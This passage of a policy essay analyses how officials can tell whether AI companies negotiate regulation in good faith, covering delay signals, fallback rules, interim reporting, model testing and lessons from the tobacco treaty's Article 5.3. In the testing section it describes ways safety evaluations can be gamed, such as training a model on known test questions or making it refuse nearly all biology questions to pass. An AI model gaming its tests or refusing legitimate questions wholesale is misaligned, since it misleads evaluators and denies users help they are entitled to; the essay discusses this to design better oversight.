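Two signals are independent in the required sense if, among false negotiators and among sincere ones taken separately, one is no more common when the other is present. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on detecting adulterated honey, suggests the cautious approach of counting only one of any strongly correlated findings. Software might help officials track signals across a long correspondence. But *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deception in negotiations, notes that researchers have tested text-based methods only on small datasets and in specific scenarios.

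Companies can also learn which signals officials look for. Suppose four of the six false negotiators who waited for a request had known about this signal and made an early offer instead. Only two of the nine false negotiators would then show the signal, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 2, and the final probability would be 46%. If all false negotiators learned to make early offers as often as sincere ones do, the signal would no longer distinguish the two groups. A company risks little by making an early offer, especially if it asks for terms it knows the other side will refuse.

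### Signals that are expensive to fake

A costly signal is more reliable because a company that wants only delay loses more by sending it than one that wants an agreement. Suppose a draft rule would cost a company $200 million a year, and the company offers to follow it from today until the talks end. If it expects to sign in six months, it would expect to spend about $100 million. If it plans to keep talking for three years, it would spend about $557 million, which is all the money it hoped to save by delaying.

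Accepting such terms is stronger evidence than refusing them, because a sincere company may also refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of sincere companies would agree to follow the draft rule but 5% of false negotiators would. If a company agrees, the probability that it is a false negotiator falls from 30% to about 5%. If it refuses, the probability rises only to about 40%.

Officials have to check that the signal is costly for the company sending it. Following the draft rule costs little for a company that already meets it, and a deposit that is large for a small company may be trivial for a large one. Sincere companies can also have good reasons to refuse, especially if they could not recover the money if the authority abandoned the rule. A refundable deposit would reduce that problem.

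The table lists signals that officials can look for during talks. The first three deserve the most weight because they concern acts by which a stalling company would lose money or control over the timing. On the fourth, a participant in the Do Not Track talks complained about how easily others could reopen old issues.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
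| Refuses to follow any of the draft rule during the talks | The company could not recover the cost if the authority dropped the rule | Whether it accepts a refundable deposit or follows the parts it does not dispute |
| Refuses to let a third party settle a disputed point | The proposed person lacks expertise or independence | Whether it suggests someone else and accepts a date for the decision |
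| Launches the disputed product during the talks | It had already committed to the launch | Dated contracts, and whether it agrees to limits it can later lift |
| Reopens points already agreed | New evidence has appeared | Whether it can show what changed, and what it offers in return |
| Makes no proposal until someone asks | It is waiting for the authority's draft | Whether it sends usable wording by an agreed date |
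| Says that an outside constraint prevents a deal | The constraint is real | Documents, an independent test or a competitor that has solved the problem |
| Sends people who cannot commit the company | The board has to approve large decisions | Whether it names who will decide and when |
| Asks for more study | Important evidence is missing | Whether it names the open question, accepts an end date and shares its own data |
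| Makes tougher demands near the deadline | It is trying to get a better price | Whether it signs if officials meet the demand |
| Replies slowly | The question is difficult or staff are busy | How quickly it replies on matters it wants to settle |
| Talks about cooperation but avoids the terms | It wants to build trust first | Whether the next meeting produces figures or wording |

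## What this means for the oversight of frontier AI

The signals of delay differ among AI companies because the companies took opposite sides on the same texts. Outsiders also know about these talks mostly from policy papers, signed commitments and news reports of private calls, which seldom reveal what an official would notice during the talks, such as a slow reply.

| Signal | What companies did, 2023 to 2026 | Points to | Missing evidence |
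|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to follow any of the draft rule | Anthropic adopted a short version of the wait it wants in law | Good faith for Anthropic, weakly | Its training schedule before the announcement |
| Refuses to let a third party settle a dispute | Six companies accepted outside auditors in the White House accord, which does not name them | Neither | Whether they would accept an auditor that an agency picks |
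| Launches the disputed product | Companies kept releasing models, mostly without any official request to wait | Neither | Whether they would accept a temporary limit |
| Reopens agreed points | Some companies weakened their safety frameworks without a clear reason | Against good faith, for those companies | Internal reasons for each change |
| Makes no proposal until asked | Five large developers published proposals | Good faith, weakly | Draft clauses from those that gave only general aims |
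| Cites an outside constraint | Meta said that even a month's delay could cost the United States its lead | Neither | An independent estimate of that lead |
| Sends people who cannot commit | Top executives signed the accord, but trade associations did much of the lobbying on bills | Neither | Which members approved the associations' positions |
| Asks for more study or time | Mistral AI and others asked the EU for a two-year pause | Delay, although Mistral AI signed the EU code within a month | What they planned to do in the two years |
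| Makes tougher demands near the deadline | OpenAI sought another way to comply with SB 53 weeks before it passed; Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump about the May 2026 order | Delay or a weaker text, weakly | Records of the calls, and terms each would have accepted |
| Replies slowly | Nothing public | Neither | Dated correspondence with officials |
| Avoids the terms | Anthropic asked for a power to block releases; OpenAI did not address it | Good faith for Anthropic, neither for OpenAI | OpenAI's position on that power |

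### Six companies

Anthropic has the best claim to good faith, since it funded a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and supported two California bills that carried penalties. Supporting a bill that would be expensive for Anthropic itself would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI's record is mixed. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI pushed to delay EU transparency requirements, and this account is the clearest evidence that a leading American developer tried to change a rule's timing. But OpenAI also backed the 90-day review in May 2026 and wants every state law to require independent audits. Its internal papers might show whether it changed its mind or wanted different things in different places.

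Meta openly opposes review before release. This is not false negotiation, because Meta isn't pretending to want an agreement. Even Zuckerberg's August call with Trump about a national regulator looks less like stalling in the fuller account from The News International, *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). According to that article, Trump placed the call, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to scrap the plan but wanted the regulator's appointees to share Trump's light-touch approach. Such appointments could weaken oversight for longer than a delay would.

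Google and xAI released models without the safety reports they had promised. This makes their promises less reliable, but releasing a report late does not delay legislation. Google's position on legislation is harder to establish because trade associations opposed SB 53 while the company itself took no clear position. The same problem affects the dispute over preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the head of one trade association as leading the industry side. Officials who hear only from an association can't tell which members wanted the position it took.

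Microsoft called for mandatory testing in December 2026, which gives legislators a specific position to hold it to. If a bill required such testing and Microsoft then asked for a later start, the company would have to explain what had changed.

### Governments can stall too

In September 2026, technology executives were asking for regulation, but neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Stalling by companies therefore can't be the only reason the United States had no federal AI law.

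Some government conduct closely matches the signals. When the president called off the signing of the May 2026 order, the developers that backed it learned they had been dealing with people who could not commit the government. That may reflect a disorganized White House more than a plan to delay.

The administration also reopened a settled question when Trump revoked the Biden order on reporting safety tests, then signed an order for a voluntary review 17 months later. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) calls this reversal "a full circle". The administration's stated policy explains it better than a hidden attempt to delay, because the administration openly rejects regulation instead of pretending to want it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the companies signed the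 accord in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This policy does lower the threat of regulation, though, so companies can offer less.

Secrecy makes the June review hard to judge. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework behind the review. There is a good security reason to keep some test questions secret, but it is much harder to see why the public should not know who reviews a model, by what date and with what consequences.

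The incoming Congress could also lose time to a dispute over which committee handles AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. They may instead have wanted to avoid delay, since existing committees can start at once, while a new panel first needs members and staff. If speed is the real concern, those committees should be willing to name a date for voting on a bill.

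The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules had a real outside constraint behind it, since anyone could check that the technical standards were missing.

### Why delay costs more when models change quickly

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tracks the *time horizon* of leading models, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/3.6 during a delay of *t* months.

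| Length of delay | Comparable case | Growth in time horizon at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | A short deadline for talks | 3 times |
| 12 months | California's gap between veto and law | 10 times |
| 16 months | The EU's postponement for systems used in areas such as hiring | 22 times |
| 36 months | The proposed federal suspension of state AI laws | 1,000 times |

The cases only illustrate how long delays can last, since progress was slower during the year California took. The trend in task length may also not last three years, and a model that can handle tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous. Still, a legislature that spends a year on a bill should expect the law to apply to very different models from those its witnesses described.

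A delayed rule can miss its target even if it passes unchanged. A threshold based on computing power will miss a later model that reaches the same ability with less computing power. The House draft of June 2026 would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, Tech Times reported. If a law named companies in this way, a newcomer could overtake all four and face no audits, yet still benefit from the suspension of state laws.

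Fast replacement also makes delay more profitable. If a model is sold for eight months before its successor replaces it, a company that postpones a testing rule by eight months can sell that model for its whole commercial life without the test. In an industry where products last ten years, the same delay would cover only a fifteenth of a product's life.

Supporters of waiting can use the same facts, because a detailed rule written today will also go out of date quickly. This is a good argument against putting test questions or fixed thresholds in a statute, but a weaker one against a law that creates the duty to test and lets an agency update the details. Companies would lobby the agency over each update, but the duty to test would apply in the meantime.

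### A deadline with a fallback rule

A *fallback rule* is a binding rule, already drafted or enacted, that takes effect if talks miss a deadline. For example, Congress could make government testing compulsory from a set date unless an agency had adopted a negotiated standard by then. California's 2018 ballot measure put similar pressure on privacy talks.

How strict the fallback has to be depends on the deadline. Take the earlier example of a company that faces a permanent rule costing $200 million a year, or $2,700 million in today's money, and pays $20 million a year for talks. Every dollar of annual cost is worth $13.50 today. If the company stalls for six months, it pays $10 million for the talks and then faces a fallback costing *F* million dollars a year. Signing now is cheaper if

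$$\frac{13.5F}{1.08^{0.5}} + 10 > 2{,}700, \quad \text{which means} \quad F > 207.$$

With a short deadline, a fallback that costs about 4% more than the negotiated rule is enough to discourage stalling. If the deadline were three years away, the fallback would have to cost about $247 million a year, or 23% more than the rule. A short deadline therefore lets a government use a mild fallback, which is easier to defend in public and does less damage if honest talks fail.

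The calculation assumes that the company believes the fallback will happen. If it sees a 30% chance that legislators will cancel the rule, the six-month fallback has to cost about $296 million a year, nearly 50% more than the negotiated rule. So the obvious way to evade a fallback is to lobby against it or challenge it in court. A company could also slow down work that the fallback depends on. Legislators can reduce the risk of such slowdowns by choosing a fallback that doesn't need new technical standards, such as giving government testers access to a model for a fixed period before release.

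Drafting a fallback before talks begin takes time, and a rushed one may contain errors. A strict fallback can also tempt officials or campaigners to stall if they prefer it to any likely compromise. A federal fallback with legal force needs either Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships after gaining six.

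### Reports and tests while talks continue

Interim reporting duties would let officials learn about models before anyone agrees on limits. These duties could cover dangerous abilities, serious incidents and thefts of model weights. Anthropic already proposes a 15-day limit for reporting stolen weights, and Meta suggests giving the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. Legislators could make both proposals mandatory for every leading developer. If either company then objected to its own proposal, that might suggest it had not made the offer in good faith.

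Reporting takes engineers' time and creates a collection of secrets that the government has to protect. A company could evade the duty to report by writing vague reports or burying the important result in hundreds of pages, and a short standard form would help prevent this. If the duty began only at public release, a company could also avoid it by keeping a powerful model for internal use. Starting the duty during training would help with that.

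Measured targets need outsiders to check them, as Germany's tests of social media companies showed. For a frontier model, testers might try to obtain help with a biological weapon and record how often they succeed. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures, and testers would have to repeat the tests for each new model. They also need expertise, as well as access that only the developer can give.

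A company could train its model on known test questions or choose friendly testers. Keeping the questions secret and assigning testers at random, which Anthropic supports, would make both harder. The company could also make its model refuse nearly every question about biology, as a platform can meet a removal target by deleting lawful posts. Testers should therefore include harmless questions from students and doctors and count the refusals.

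### Who can commit, and what they asked for

Before the first negotiating session, each side could name the person who can agree to a deal on its behalf and the date by which a board or minister will approve it. Officials would then spend less time on terms that someone else later rejects. But senior people have little time, and this arrangement could give the largest companies even more access to ministers. A company can also get around the arrangement by replacing its negotiator or saying that its board unexpectedly refused.

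The authority behind a commitment should come from the company, not from one executive. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang signed the White House accord for Nvidia in September 2026, resigned as chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later. A successor might have felt little obligation to keep a promise that was only "morally binding".

Officials could make delay easier to detect by publishing each company's position on specific clauses, including the wording it wants, the start date it accepts and its reason for any change. Outsiders could then see whether a company had reopened an agreed point or made a new demand near the deadline. But companies may speak less frankly in public, and officials would have to remove security details and genuine trade secrets.

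Tobacco regulation shows how companies could avoid such a record. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that most countries that disclosed contacts with the industry published only basic facts, such as dates and broad topics. Rules about meetings also left out letters and telephone calls. The same gap in AI rules would have hidden the calls to Trump in May and August 2026. A useful register would cover any request to change a clause, however it was made, and would require trade associations to name the members that supported it.

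### Expiry dates for voluntary deals

An expiry date forces officials to decide again whether a voluntary agreement is good enough. The 2023 White House commitments were to last until regulation replaced them, so no one had to make that decision. An agreement could instead lapse after 12 months unless an outside auditor found that the companies had kept it.

A company might invest less in a program that could end within a year. It might also behave well only just before the audit, or count on officials to renew the deal out of habit. Unannounced checks and a published reason for each renewal would make both harder. But expiry alone puts little pressure on a company that would be happy to have no commitments. If the deal lapses without a replacement, the public loses whatever protection it gave, so an expiry date works best with a fallback rule that takes effect when the deal ends.

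Expiry dates can also limit what companies gain from a deal. The House draft would have suspended state laws for three years, which would have given companies a reason to negotiate again, although three years is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

### Article 5.3 and how few countries applied it

All these safeguards assume that governments will keep negotiating with companies, while Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty, which is meant to protect health policy from the industry, assumes the opposite. Countries later agreed on guidelines for applying it, which are reprinted in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013).

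Under the tobacco guidelines, governments should reject voluntary arrangements with the industry, limit contact to what is strictly necessary, refuse its help with drafting laws, and keep its employees off bodies that set health policy. Officials should disclose plans to work for a tobacco company after they leave government. Governments should also require accurate information from companies, but this duty to inform officials doesn't give companies a right to bargain with them.

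Fooks and colleagues checked 155 countries against 24 of the recommendations and found that countries had implemented only 16% of them. Just eight countries had acted on more than half. Much of the compliance came from older conflict-of-interest laws unrelated to the treaty, and few countries had formally banned voluntary arrangements.

The 16% could be too low or too high. The researchers relied on governments' own reports and got few replies to their emails, so they probably missed some informal practices. But they gave full credit when a country had only partly carried out a recommendation.

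The rules that did exist often covered only health ministries, so companies could approach other ministries instead. Only two countries had formal rules against industry help with drafting that explicitly covered other ministries, and only four had rules that explicitly covered third parties acting for the industry. The *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025) reports that companies still target ministries of finance, trade and agriculture. The index ranks 100 countries and comes from groups that campaign against the industry. New Zealand fell from 2nd place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025 after a new government reversed the country's tobacco policies. According to Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), 46 countries got worse and 34 improved.

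Some governments have put the rules into practice. The *Handbook on the Implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3* (2025), by the tobacco control organization GGTC, gives several examples. In Canada, two officials must attend any meeting with the industry, where they mainly listen, and the government publishes a summary. Australia's guidance prohibits voluntary agreements but does not require officials to publish their records of meetings. Botswana requires meetings and their minutes to be public, and people who break its rules on partnerships can face fines or prison. France funds a private group that can take violators to court.

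### Should AI have an Article 5.3?

Supporters of protecting AI oversight from company influence can point out that officials' dependence on companies makes such protection more necessary, because an official who needs a developer's engineers to explain a model will have trouble noticing when the explanation serves the developer's interests. Companies also had far more meetings with EU officials on AI than civil society groups did. Rules on public minutes, advisory posts and later jobs would not stop officials from learning how a model works.

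There are also strong reasons not to copy the whole article. The comparison with tobacco is weak because governments want most AI products to succeed. Governments also need models to test, and in the United States companies provide much of the access before release voluntarily. A ban on voluntary arrangements would end that access before a law had replaced it. A ban on help with drafting would make officials ignore Anthropic's detailed proposals along with Meta's objections. Companies with friends in the White House could still contact them informally, so the ban might mostly silence companies that follow the rules.

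Canada's listen-only meetings would be a particularly poor fit for AI oversight. While a tobacco regulator can learn what it needs about cigarettes from independent scientists, an AI regulator has to ask the developer why a model failed a test, request another version and argue about the answer.

The disagreement is largely about whether governments can get knowledge and access without offering companies influence in return. At present they often can't. A law could change that by requiring developers to provide models, test results and staff to answer questions, and by funding enough government experts to understand what developers provide. The guidelines already allow contact that is strictly necessary to regulate, which would cover these exchanges.

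Until AI companies are required to give governments access to their models, governments could adopt the parts of Article 5.3 that do not reduce access. They could publish their contacts with AI companies, bar company employees from bodies that set the rules, and apply both measures to the White House and trade ministries as well as the agency that tests models. They could also accept voluntary commitments but not treat them as a reason to postpone a bill. Once access is compulsory, officials can reject a weak code without losing access to the models it covers.
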